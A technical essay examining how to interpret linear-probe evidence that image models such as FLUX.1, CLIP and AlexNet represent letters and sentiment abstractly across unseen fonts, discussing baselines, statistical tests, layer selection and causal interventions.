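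The comparison between layers is the strongest evidence. If the fonts had been near copies of one another, a probe that matched stroke positions should have transferred from the latents too. Vector length can't explain the result either, because vectors from the first and last transformer layers are as long as those from the middle. This suggests that the representation of the letters changes as it passes through the network.

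The change may depend on the other letters in the picture. Chang and colleagues built their grids for an inpainting test in which the same word appears many times, sometimes in two fonts, and they don't say whether the images they probed mixed fonts. If they did, a G in the test font could appear in the same picture as G's in a training font. Attention could then copy information from the familiar G's to the unfamiliar one, perhaps only because they occupy the same place in the word. The autoencoder could do little of this because it works mostly on small neighbourhoods. Using only one font in each picture, with the letters in random order, would show whether such copying explains the change.

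The plot also shows each probe's accuracy on its own training data, but it does not show a ceiling for the unseen fonts, which would be the accuracy of a probe both trained and tested on them. Without that ceiling, a moderate score in the middle layers would be hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues also do not report results for probes on raw pixels or on an untrained transformer, which would show how much of the transfer requires training.

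### Three tests of unequal difficulty

The three tests would differ in difficulty even if FLUX.1 treated all three properties alike, so their results don't establish that it represents style first and letters later.

A font tends to repeat its features from letter to letter. If its B has heavy strokes, its R usually does too, and a serif at the foot of an H looks much like one at the foot of an M. These features are also small, so the latents for a few neighbouring blocks can represent them. When a font probe is trained on most of the alphabet, its training letters therefore contain nearly all the parts that make up the unseen letters.

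Capitals share a simpler cue, their height. Thirteen of the lower-case letters, such as a, c and m, have no stroke rising above the body of the letter or hanging below it. If all the characters sit on the same line at the same size, then in almost any font the upper part of the cell is empty for these letters and contains ink for every capital. A probe could do well by measuring height in some parts of the cell, without representing case in a way that would apply to a capital and a small letter of equal height.

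Letters have no such feature that stays constant across fonts, as Hofstadter argued of the capital A. The lower-case "g", for example, comes in two different designs. The letter probe also has to choose among at least 26 labels, while the capitalisation probe has only two.

The number of training conditions also affects a probe's score. With a few letters held out, the font probe still has dozens of letters to learn from, but the letter probe may have only a handful of fonts. Suppose the directions separating two labels have a cosine of 0.2 between any two conditions, and the labels are as distinct as in the earlier examples, with $\|u\|/2\sigma = 2$. A probe that averages three directions has a cosine of 0.29 with a new one and classifies 72% of its examples correctly. With forty directions, the cosine is 0.43 and the accuracy is 80%. The font probe would therefore score higher even if the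 model represented fonts and letters equally abstractly.

### Filling in missing letters

Chang and colleagues also tested whether FLUX.1 Fill could complete the grids. In the "repeat word" version, one word fills the whole image and a single line differs from the rest in font or case. In the "word pairs" version, each pair shows a word in an ordinary and a changed form. The model had to fill in a masked character in the changed form, and the prompt was empty so that the model had only the image to work from. The tests used four fonts, with 50 images per setting and 30 attempts per image. The researchers ran every setting with English words and with random strings.

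| What changes in the grid | Correct letter: words | Correct letter: random strings | Correct case or font: words | Correct case or font: random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case, repeat word | 39.6% | 23.9% | 56.9% | 51.7% |
| Case, word pairs | 16.4% | 2.0% | 67.6% | 64.4% |
| Font, repeat word | 12.1% | 17.2% | 19.8% | 26.4% |
| Font, word pairs | 6.5% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 30.0% |
| Guessing | 2.0% | 2.0% | 50% (case), 25% (font) | 50% (case), 25% (font) |

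Most of the letter scores are well above 2%, but automatic scoring lowers all of them. A text recogniser identified the letters, and a separate network identified the fonts. About 30% of the filled patches were unrecognisable even at the best grid size, and the recogniser's reported accuracy on printed English is 86.79%. If that accuracy applies to single letters, a model that wrote the right character in every legible patch would score about 61%. FLUX.1 Fill is also weak at lettering without further training. In *StyleText* (2026), it wrote only partly legible words when asked to add text to scenes, and fine-tuning on suitable examples raised its character accuracy by 20.9 percentage points.

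The letter scores for the font grids are poor evidence of abstraction for another reason. A letter counts as correct whatever its font, and in the repeat-word grids the same letter appears in the neighbouring lines, so the model can score by copying it. The model chose the right font for only 19.8% of the masked characters in words, which is below chance, as one would expect if it often copied the font of the surrounding lines. Chang and colleagues do not report how often the letter and the font were both right, but it can't have been more than 17.2% of the time in any setting.

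Copying works less well when the case changes, because an attempt then counts only if both the letter and its case are right. With random strings, spelling can't help either, so the 23.9% in that setting looks like evidence that the model connects capitals with their lower-case forms, though some of it may still come from copying. The letters c, o, s, v, w, x and z have nearly the same shape in both cases, and the recogniser was given only the single patch, so it had little information for telling the two cases apart. If the strings used all letters equally often and the recogniser guessed the case of these seven, a model that only copied would score about 13%, minus any losses from illegible patches, so that is a more suitable baseline than 2%.

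### Clusters that don't match the letters

Chang and colleagues also grouped the letter vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest average. With 25 clusters, the autoencoder's latents formed clusters that mostly shared a font or a case. At layer 31, in the middle of the transformer, the clusters were largely uninterpretable.

K-means can fail to group images by letter at about the same depth where the letter probe succeeds, because k-means uses the distance between whole vectors, whereas a probe can ignore most of the vector. Suppose letter identity accounts for 2% of the variance at a layer. The squared distance between images of two different letters is then, on average, only about 2% greater than between two images of the same letter, so the clusters will follow whatever makes up the other 98%. A probe can still classify every letter correctly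 if its weights pick out the 2%.

The University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* used pictures of objects in many artistic styles and measured how often each picture's nearest neighbour in the late layers of several image encoders had the same style. This happened less than 1% of the time. Training a linear map on the same activations raised the figure to about 88%. The clusters in FLUX.1 therefore don't contradict the probe result, but they do suggest that letter identity isn't the main difference between vectors at layer 31.

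### Four fonts are four observations

When testing whether a letter probe works on new fonts in general, the sample size is the number of unseen fonts, even if the score comes from thousands of images. Images of the same font aren't independent tests. Twenty images of a Helvetica G differ only slightly, and if Helvetica happens to resemble a training font, the probe will score higher on all of its letters.

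Chang and colleagues do not report how many fonts or train–test splits they used for the probes, and they give no error bars. Suppose they used the same four fonts as in the inpainting test and held out each in turn, giving four scores. If the probe were as likely to score below chance as above it on a new font, all four scores would be above chance with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$. A two-sided sign test also counts the case where all four are below chance, so $p = 0.125$. This misses the usual 0.05 threshold even though the probe beat chance on every font. The same result on five fonts would give 0.0625, and on six, 0.031.

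The sign test is harsh because it ignores how far above chance the scores are. If the probe scored 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% on the four fonts, a 95% confidence interval for the average over fonts would run from 67% to 88%, well above the 4% expected from guessing. With scores of 10%, 15%, 60% and 80%, the interval would cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%, even though all four scores beat chance. Researchers should therefore publish the score for each font. These intervals assume that the fonts are a random sample and that the four splits are independent, but any two splits share two training fonts. If two of the four fonts are closely related, the effective sample is smaller than four.

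Testing more images, covering all 26 letters, can make a researcher confident that a probe beats guessing in Helvetica. It doesn't show how well the probe would do in a font nobody has tried.

### Choosing the layer

The transformer has more than fifty layers, and a researcher who reports only the accuracy of the best layer will overstate how well letters transfer. Suppose the true accuracy is 30% at each of fifty layers and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the fifty scores will average about 41%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors tend to be correlated and the real overstatement would be smaller.

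One remedy is to choose the layer using some of the held-out fonts and report the score on others. With four fonts, one could train the probe on two, choose the layer using the third and report the score on the fourth. Another remedy is to fix the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this for three language models by choosing a layer about 44% of the way through each. When they later tried ten depths, the chosen layer's average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best in every model. They did tune another setting, and for that they picked the best value on one held-out set and required it to succeed again on a second.

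This problem affects Chang and colleagues' main claim less than it would affect a single best score. They describe a range of middle layers where the letter probe transfers, and random errors are more likely to produce isolated peaks than a broad rise. But every layer was scored on the same fonts, so an unusually easy font would raise scores across the whole range and still leave the curve smooth.

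### Whether FLUX.1 uses the letter directions

A probe can read information that the network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, yet probes distinguished past from present in new sentences with around 80% accuracy. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, accuracy fell to 60–63%.

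In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing that information. They trained a linear probe on the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words, and deleted the part of each activation that the probe's weights could read. They then trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Removing information about parts of speech, which a probe could read with 92% accuracy, lowered word-prediction accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.

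In those runs BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase beginnings lowered the score by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random removal, so the model may use phrase beginnings slightly in this setting.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these removal tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the linguistic ones. For detailed parts of speech, the original method had to remove 765 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions. Another method, which removes one direction per label based on the average activation for that label, needed only 45. Parts of speech passed this stricter test as well, since removing those 45 directions lowered word prediction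 accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random ones left it at 93.9%.

More recent experiments change a network's activations along a probe's direction and check whether its output changes to match. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to read people's birth years from the language model Llama-2-7B. They then took the model's activation for one person and replaced the part along the probe's direction with the corresponding part for someone born in another decade. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction brought the model's answers no closer to the new decade. A probe trained with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, fitted less well, but swapping along its direction roughly halved the squared error.

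Emneby and colleagues trace the failure to directions in which the activations hardly vary. If $v$ is one of the main directions of variation in the data (a principal component), the probe's weight along it is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}(v, f)}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $f$ is the property, $\text{cov}(v, f)$ is its covariance with the activations along $v$, $\sigma_v^2$ is their variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, a tiny accidental covariance divided by an even tinier variance gives a huge weight. Letter vectors with 49,152 numbers have plenty of room for such directions, and Chang and colleagues don't say what penalty they used, if any.

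Even a good probe may not give the best direction for changing a model's output. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three language models, and in all six cases the direction that best predicted the concept differed from the one that most changed the model's behaviour. A probe may also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B into features and removed some of them from the activations. Removing features that both the probe and the model's answer depended on flipped 13–27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

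A statistically significant probe score is also not enough to establish whether the network uses a direction. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632, significantly above chance, had no effect on behaviour. Removing one that scored 0.778 in another model reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. Even a high score does not guarantee that the network uses the direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between a probe's confidence about individual medical questions and the effect of steering on them.

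Chang and colleagues did not intervene on the letter directions, but others have run causal tests on image generators. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues found an arrangement of hue, saturation and lightness in FLUX.1's autoencoder latents and used it to predict and change colours. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes copying activations from one generation into another to find which attention layers determine the wording of text in images. Those layers contain less than 1% of the models' parameters. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) applies a similar copying method to FLUX.2.

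To test letters, a researcher could take an inpainting grid that repeats a word containing a G in a font absent from the probe's training data, and shift the middle-layer activations of every visible G along the direction from G to Q. If FLUX.1 Fill uses that direction when generating letters, it should start filling the masked cell with a Q in the same font. Shifts of equal size in random directions would show how often disturbing the activations is enough to change the letter.

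## Sentiment in unseen fonts in the image encoder CLIP

In an earlier study, *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, Vennam, Singh and colleagues rendered sentences in twelve fonts and trained probes to classify each sentence as positive or negative. Unlike the FLUX.1 study, this study reported a ceiling for every font and a score for every pairing of training and test fonts. Most of the probes worked almost as well in a new font as in the one they were trained on. However, the study's controls don't rule out that the probes detected the shapes of particular words rather than sentiment.

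### Probing for something with no picture

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. Training moves the vector for an image closer to the vector for its own caption and further from those for other captions. The captions mostly describe what a picture shows, but *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about half of CLIP's training images contain text, and that most of those have captions repeating it. Learning to read that text would therefore help the image encoder match images to their captions.

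*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) had already shown that the image encoder can match a picture of the word "playground" with a photograph of a playground at a rate well above chance. Vennam and colleagues chose sentiment because they wanted a property that no photograph shows. They used two encoders, OpenClip and LAION-CLIP, and sentences from MR and SST2, two collections of film-review text labelled positive or negative. The study was a workshop poster at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, and both encoders are now old.

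For each font, they trained a linear probe on the encoder's final output, a single vector for the whole image. They then scored each probe on new sentences in all twelve fonts, so a probe that had memorised its training sentences would fail even in its own font. A transfer score measures how well a probe handles new sentences and a new font together.

The scores are F1 scores. For one label, F1 combines the share of the probe's answers with that label that are right with the share of the true cases that it finds. The published figures are probably averages over both labels, because the lowest entries in the tables are 0.33. If half the sentences are positive, a probe that gives every sentence the same label gets this average (0.67 for that label and 0 for the other). With this averaging, random guessing scores 0.5, and F1 equals accuracy when a probe makes equally many errors on each label.

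### Reading a train-by-test table

Here are four of the twelve fonts, from the results for LAION-CLIP on MR. Roboto is a plain sans-serif, Kenia a decorative face with gaps in its strokes, Dancing Script a joined-up script, and Grey Qo a thin, slanting calligraphic hand.

| Trained on | Tested on Roboto | Tested on Kenia | Tested on Dancing Script | Tested on Grey Qo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roboto | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
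| Kenia | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dancing Script | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Grey Qo | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Each diagonal entry is the score of a probe trained and tested on the same font, and it serves as the ceiling for the transfer scores in its column. The Roboto probe scores 0.73 on Kenia, the same as Kenia's own probe, so there is no drop in score when transferring from Roboto to Kenia.

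The Roboto probe scores 0.66 on Grey Qo, the same as a probe trained on Grey Qo. In the full table, all twelve probes score between 0.64 and 0.68 on Grey Qo, whatever they were trained on, probably because LAION-CLIP has trouble reading that font. Comparing along the row, where the Roboto probe drops from 0.74 on Roboto to 0.66 on Grey Qo, would wrongly suggest a partial failure to transfer.

The bottom row is different because the Grey Qo probe scores between 0.58 and 0.62 on the other eleven fonts, most of which have ceilings above 0.70. So training on Grey Qo produces a poor probe for other fonts, even though the Roboto probe does as well on Grey Qo as the Grey Qo probe does.

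Across the table, the twelve ceilings average 0.72 and the 132 transfer scores average 0.68. The Roboto probe never scores more than 0.02 below the ceiling of the font it is tested on. Differences that small are not worth interpreting, because Vennam and colleagues give no error bars and a score of 0.7 on 1,000 test sentences would have a standard error of about 0.014.

A ceiling in these tables is also only one probe's score. In the results for OpenClip on SST2, the probe trained on Just Another Hand, a cramped handwriting font, scored 0.61 on that font, and the other eleven probes all scored higher on it, up to 0.72. The encoder's output evidently contained more information about sentiment than the font's own probe had used. When several probes beat the ceiling, the best score in the column is a better estimate of how well a probe can detect sentiment in that font.

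### When transfer works in only one direction

The most lopsided pair of fonts was Dancing Script and Roboto, for OpenClip on MR. A probe trained on Dancing Script scored 0.74 on Roboto, close to Roboto's ceiling of 0.78, but a probe trained on Roboto scored only 0.57 on Dancing Script, whose ceiling was 0.65.

Neuroscientists have often seen this in brain scans. For example, a classifier trained on scans of people looking at objects and tested on scans of people touching them may do much better or much worse than one trained on touching and tested on looking. In *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019) simulated three possible causes in an imaginary brain region of 900 measurement points (voxels), up to 392 of which carried information about the two conditions.

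One cause of the asymmetry was a difference in noise. When both datasets had an identical underlying pattern, a classifier trained on the noisier one and tested on the cleaner one did better than the reverse, by more than 10 percentage points when one dataset was very noisy and the other fairly clean. Partial overlap between the informative voxels in the two datasets produced no asymmetry when the noise was equal, but it meant that a smaller difference in noise was enough to cause one. Asymmetry also arose when every informative voxel in one dataset was informative in the other, which had additional informative voxels. Training on the dataset with fewer informative voxels then transferred better, because the classifier learned only cues that also existed in the other dataset. This happened even with equal noise when one dataset had a fifth as many informative voxels as the other.

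In an earlier brain-imaging study, a classifier for numbers transferred from digits to patterns of dots but not from dots to digits. The researchers used the subset explanation, inferring that only some of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots also respond to digits. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck object that this conclusion requires first showing that the two datasets are about equally noisy.

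At first sight, both noise and subsets could explain the gap between Roboto and Dancing Script. OpenClip reads Dancing Script less well on MR, so it is the noisier font, and its usable cues might be a subset of Roboto's. But the same two fonts behave differently in the study's other tables, and so does Grey Qo:

| Encoder and dataset | Roboto → Dancing Script | Dancing Script → Roboto | Roboto → Grey Qo | Grey Qo → Roboto |
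|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClip, MR | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| OpenClip, SST2 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| LAION-CLIP, MR | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| LAION-CLIP, SST2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Grey Qo is a fairer test of the noise explanation, because its ceiling is at least 0.08 below Roboto's in all four tables. If noise explained the asymmetry, Grey Qo to Roboto should always be the better direction. It is better in one table, equal in one and worse in two. This may be because an encoder's errors are unlike the noise in a brain scan. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck added fresh random noise to every trial, whereas CLIP always gives the same output for the same image. If CLIP confuses two letters in Grey Qo, it may confuse them throughout the training set, and a probe can fit its weights to the confusion.

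The angle between the two fonts' sentiment directions can't explain the gap either, since it is the same whichever font the probe is trained on. If we treat F1 as accuracy in the transfer formula from the monkey research, a cosine of 0.83 would account for the F1 of 0.74 from Dancing Script to Roboto. The best probe on Dancing Script scores about 0.7, so the same cosine predicts about 0.67 from Roboto to Dancing Script, well above the actual 0.57.

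The other scores on Dancing Script make explanations based on noise or subsets even harder to believe. The twelve OpenClip probes score as follows on Dancing Script, in the order in which Vennam and colleagues list the training fonts: 0.57, 0.59, 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65, 0.71, 0.70, 0.70. The last three were trained on Shadows into Light, Playwrite and Kenia. Kenia looks nothing like Dancing Script, and it is about as legible to OpenClip as Roboto is. Probes trained on Kenia and Roboto also transfer well to each other's fonts, at 0.74 and 0.75, so they should do about equally well on a third font. But on Dancing Script, the Kenia probe scores 0.13 higher than the Roboto probe, and also higher than the probe trained on Dancing Script itself.

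The score climbs with a font's position in the list, so the procedure may be at fault. For example, the Dancing Script images may have changed partway through the experiment. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the same encoder has a ceiling of 0.76 for Dancing Script on SST2. Another possible cause is a shifted threshold. If the right threshold gives an F1 of 0.70, moving it by 1.1 standard deviations of the probe's output would reduce F1 to 0.57, even if the probe's direction stayed the same. Publishing the AUROC for each pair of fonts would show whether the threshold was at fault. Rendering the Dancing Script sentences again and rescoring all twelve probes would test for a procedural fault.

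van den Hurk and Op de Beeck recommend reporting both directions and judging whether two conditions share a representation by the better one. For Roboto and Grey Qo this is sound advice. A Roboto probe that matches Grey Qo's own probe has found a direction that works in both fonts, and the reverse failure shows only that Grey Qo is a poor font to learn from. For someone who plans to use the probe, however, only the direction from the training data to the intended use matters.

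### What the cipher controls leave untested

A probe could classify many film reviews correctly without any representation of sentiment, by detecting words such as "good" and "dull" and adding up a weight for each. If CLIP represents the word "good" in much the same way in every font, such a probe would also transfer between fonts. The representation it used would then be abstract with respect to font, but it would encode the identity of words rather than sentiment.

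Vennam and colleagues tried to rule this out with two control tasks. In one, they replaced every letter with the letter nine places later in the alphabet, so "good" became "pxxm", and they also tried a shift of thirteen. The cipher removes the meaning but keeps the patterns, because a word that signals a positive review still appears as the same string every time. In the other, they shuffled all the characters in each sentence, including the spaces, which preserves only the sentence's length and mix of characters.

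Probes trained and tested on enciphered text scored 0.58 to 0.63 across the four tables, and those on jumbled text scored 0.53 to 0.58. Probes on ordinary Roboto text scored 0.72 to 0.78. Some of the probes' success on ordinary text therefore comes from letter patterns, but clearly not all of it.

The cipher removes a word's familiarity along with its meaning, and either loss could lower the score. CLIP was trained on many English words and hardly any strings like "pxxm", so it probably distinguishes "good" from "food" more reliably than "pxxm" from "oxxm".

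Vennam and colleagues also report that the control probes do not generalise across fonts, scoring close to 0.5. They take this as further evidence that transfer between fonts depends on meaning. But they rendered the enciphered and jumbled sentences only in Roboto. When they tested a cipher probe on Kenia, the sentences were in plain English, so the test removed the cipher as well as changing the font. The Kenia sentences contained no strings such as "pxxm" that the probe could have learned to detect.

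The paper's tables show that the probe trained on text shifted by nine letters scored between 0.47 and 0.50 on plain text in Roboto, the font it was trained on. It did just as badly there as in unseen fonts, so the change of font did not cause the failure.

The experiment lacked a control in which the enciphered sentences are rendered in all twelve fonts, and a probe trained on enciphered Roboto is tested on enciphered Kenia. If the score stayed near 0.6, word-shape cues would transfer between fonts, and the transfer of the ordinary probes would be weak evidence that they detect meaning. If it fell to 0.5, the cues that remain after enciphering would be specific to one font, and the ordinary probes would have to be using something else to transfer.

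Even the second result could be explained by familiar words. To rule this out, a researcher could hold out vocabulary as well as fonts, training on sentences whose opinions rest on words like "superb" and "dreadful" and testing on sentences that use "delightful" and "tedious". Only a probe that detected sentiment, rather than individual words, would keep working on the test sentences.

Vennam and colleagues also measured how similar the image encoder's outputs were for every pair of captions in a set of 1,000 image captions, and compared the pattern of similarities with that of the language model Llama 3. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when the two patterns match perfectly. OpenClip scored 0.13 for captions in Grey Qo, 0.19 in Roboto and 0.27 in Kenia, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 for the enciphered and jumbled captions. CLIP's own text encoder, which they had expected to set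 an upper limit, scored 0.23. So the image encoder captures some of the relations between sentences, though this comparison has the same weakness as the cipher control, because the scrambled captions are unfamiliar as well as meaningless.

### Newer encoders and the newest tests

Karki and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of 143 kinds of object and tested them on pictures of the objects' printed names, then did the reverse. The condition that changes between training and testing is whether the image shows an object or a word, rather than the font. Matching word shapes could not explain success on this test, because a photograph of a horse contains no letters to match.

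In a CLIP model with about a billion parameters, this transfer appeared only in the last tenth of the network. In two encoders of similar size trained on images without captions, transfer stayed near chance at every layer, although classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of image, either photographs or printed words, did well. A much larger image-only encoder, with seven billion parameters and more training data, showed some transfer.

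In the last layers of CLIP, a photograph of a horse was also closer to the printed word "horse" than to "house", and the margin grew with depth. This is better evidence of meaning than the sentiment result, but it covers only the names of visible things. Karki and colleagues average the two directions of transfer into one score, so the score would not show an asymmetry like the one between Roboto and Grey Qo.

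They also probed printed words for broader categories, such as animal or tool, and for whether a word is abstract or concrete. Each word appeared only once, so the test words were always new. They also checked how well a probe could do from blank rectangles as wide as the words, which is a good way to measure how much length contributes. However, they split the words at random, and the same rendering styles could occur in training and test. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well the probes would work on unseen fonts.

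Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, are more sceptical about how much meaning CLIP-like models capture. They compared pairs of words that mean the same but look different with pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. Most of the improvement through the later layers came from telling similar spellings apart, and a clear separation by meaning emerged only in the final block. Vennam and colleagues probed the final output, where meaning was most likely to be found, but a probe could easily use spelling there too.

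Visual style can also move the representation along the direction a sentiment probe would read. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026), changing the colour of a printed word shifted CLIP's output between positive and negative. A probe with a fixed threshold would then make errors unrelated to the text. The experiments did not vary the font.

Nobody seems to have repeated the font-by-font sentiment test on newer encoders. The closest evidence comes from complete vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model that answers questions. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B general-knowledge questions as images. It answered 68.5% correctly in Arial and about as many in two ordinary serif fonts, but 64.5% in Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *Reading, Not Thinking* and found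 that font choice could change accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, with handwriting again the worst.

*Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) seems to contradict them. It reports no clear effect of font on whether a model answers a question the same way in text and in an image. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difference between measuring consistency and measuring accuracy. Another likely reason is that the 2025 paper counted only questions whose text the model had transcribed correctly, which excludes most of the errors an illegible font can cause. If so, fonts affect these models mainly through legibility, as Grey Qo did in CLIP.

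Newer encoders also seem to represent more of what a printed sentence means. *MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025) rendered pairs of English sentences as images and measured how closely encoders' similarity scores matched people's judgements. One of the original CLIP models scored 64.5 out of 100, a later encoder of the same type scored 72.0, and the best model built on a language model scored 81.8. It would be surprising if sentiment no longer transferred between ordinary fonts in models like these, but these scores don't measure that transfer, and testing it would take little compute.

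## Letter recognition in networks never taught letters

A probe can tell letters apart in unseen fonts even when the network was trained only to classify photographs of objects, because such networks contain enough information about shape. A high transfer score in FLUX.1 or CLIP is therefore weak evidence of a letter concept unless it is clearly higher than the score general shape features achieve on the same test.

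### Ten descriptions of a letter

Janini and Konkle (2018), in *General Shape Features Allow for Categorization of Written Symbols Across Font Variation*, asked whether people need special visual features to recognise letters, or whether the features they use for objects are enough. They drew the ten digits, the 26 lowercase letters and their capitals in 180 fonts, and described each image in ten ways. The simplest was the list of pixel values. The second, gist, is a measure designed for photographs of scenes, and records roughly which edge orientations occur in each part of an image. The third, normalised contour curvature, records how often an outline bends inwards or outwards, regardless of its position or rotation. The other seven came from the seven layers of AlexNet, a network trained to classify objects in photographs.

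Classifiers beat chance with all ten descriptions. Pixels did worst, contour curvature and AlexNet's first layer did moderately well, and Gist and AlexNet's other six layers came close to perfect. The Gist result is the most surprising, because Gist is a fixed formula not trained on data.

Position may explain part of the gap between pixels and AlexNet. Janini and Konkle summed each feature's activations across the whole image in AlexNet's convolutional layers, so a curve counted the same wherever it appeared. A pixel probe has a separate weight for every location, so when a letter is slightly wider in a new font, its strokes fall under the wrong weights. Scaling and centring the letters first would make pixels a fairer baseline.

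AlexNet's training photographs, from ImageNet, also included some writing, in categories such as street signs, menus and crossword puzzles. But none of the labels were letters, so the training did not directly reward grouping the G's together.

### Which fonts the classifiers had seen

Janini and Konkle don't say in their two-page paper how they divided the fonts between training and test. With one image of each symbol per font, even a random split of the images would test the classifier on new shapes. But the training set could contain the same letter in a closely related font, and other letters in the test font.

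The full-length follow-up, *General object-based features account for letter perception* (Janini, Hamblin and colleagues, 2022), does specify the split. The researchers trained linear classifiers on random sets of fonts and sizes and tested them on the rest. In layers 3 to 7 of the object-trained AlexNet, average accuracy on small letters was 95–97%. Transfer to unseen fonts therefore doesn't require a network that has learned to recognise letters.

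These figures measure accuracy at telling two letters apart, where guessing gives 50%, so they can't be compared directly with the score of a 26-way probe. At 96%, an image is misclassified in an average of one of its 25 pairings with other letters. If all the letters were equally easy to confuse and the scatter around their averages were normal, 96% on pairs would correspond to about 68% on a choice among 26. Some letters are easier to confuse than others, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

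Janini and colleagues also tested pixels and an untrained AlexNet, but they compared both with people's judgements of letter similarity and did not report how accurately letters could be classified from either. This split therefore still lacks the baselines needed to support a claim of transfer.

### Reading a 90% score

Suppose a letter probe on a network scores 90% on unseen fonts, a pixel probe scores 30% on the same fonts, and the within-condition ceiling is 98%. Matching strokes by position then mostly fails, and the network accounts for 60 of the 68 points between the pixel baseline and the ceiling. The latents of FLUX.1's autoencoder served as a rough baseline of this kind.

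If a baseline scores 85% instead, the network adds only 5 of the remaining 13 points. What that means depends on which baseline it is:

| Baseline scoring 85% | What it suggests about the 90% |
|---|---|
| Pixels | The test fonts resemble the training fonts so closely that matching strokes is nearly enough. |
| The same network with random weights | The architecture provides most of the transfer, and training adds little. |
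| A network trained on objects | General visual features provide most of the transfer, and experience with text adds little. |

A 5-point advantage could also result from which fonts happened to be tested. If the network beat the baseline by 12, 9 and 1 points on three fonts and lost by 2 on a fourth, the average advantage would be 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 15. Researchers should therefore compare the two scores font by font.

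The baseline probes also need the same training images as the network probe, and the same care in choosing the penalty on large weights. A pixel probe with 4,096 inputs can overfit even when a probe on 256 summed features doesn't, which would make the network look better than it is.

When the baseline is high, the test can't determine whether the network has a letter concept, because a probe can pass without one. Networks that both score near the ceiling can also differ greatly. Janini and colleagues trained a second AlexNet only on small letters, in 2,344 fonts and in handwriting, until it named 95.2% of test letters correctly. Then they measured the distance between every pair of letters in each network. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.98 in the first layer but only 0.30 in the seventh, although both networks support accurate letter classification.

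### Changing the shape along with the font

A harder test is to train the probe on capitals and score it on lowercase letters. "A" and "a" look quite different, so shape features that carry over between fonts don't help much. The test should use only letters such as A, D, E, G and R, because a probe could match C with c or O with o by shape alone. A probe trained on pixels should then score about chance. If it scores higher, the capital and lowercase forms are still too similar.

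Other scripts allow similar tests. Japanese has two sets of characters, hiragana and katakana, that write the same syllables. Most pairs look different, but a test would have to leave out the two characters for "he", which are nearly identical. Arabic letters change shape with their position in a word.

Training a probe on written letters and testing it on spoken ones removes visual similarity altogether. This test requires a network that processes images and sound in a shared layer, and it introduces a new surface cue, because the names of B, D and E rhyme.

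Psychologists call a letter form that stays the same across fonts an allograph. The two-storey "a" of most book typefaces, the round, single-storey "a" of Futura and the capital "A" are three allographs of the same letter. They share an abstract letter identity. A probe that works on unseen fonts may have found only allographs. If it was trained on capitals and also works on small letters, that is better evidence that it has found an abstract identity.

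Some people with reading disorders can recognize letter shapes but have difficulty with abstract letter identities. In *Letter Representations in the Mind and Brain*, Rothlein (2015) reviews the case of GV, who after a stroke could distinguish real letters from invented ones perfectly but was only 63% accurate at matching capitals with small letters. Two other patients, ET and LHD, had a similar pattern but could still match letters across fonts, so they would pass a test on unseen fonts despite this difficulty.

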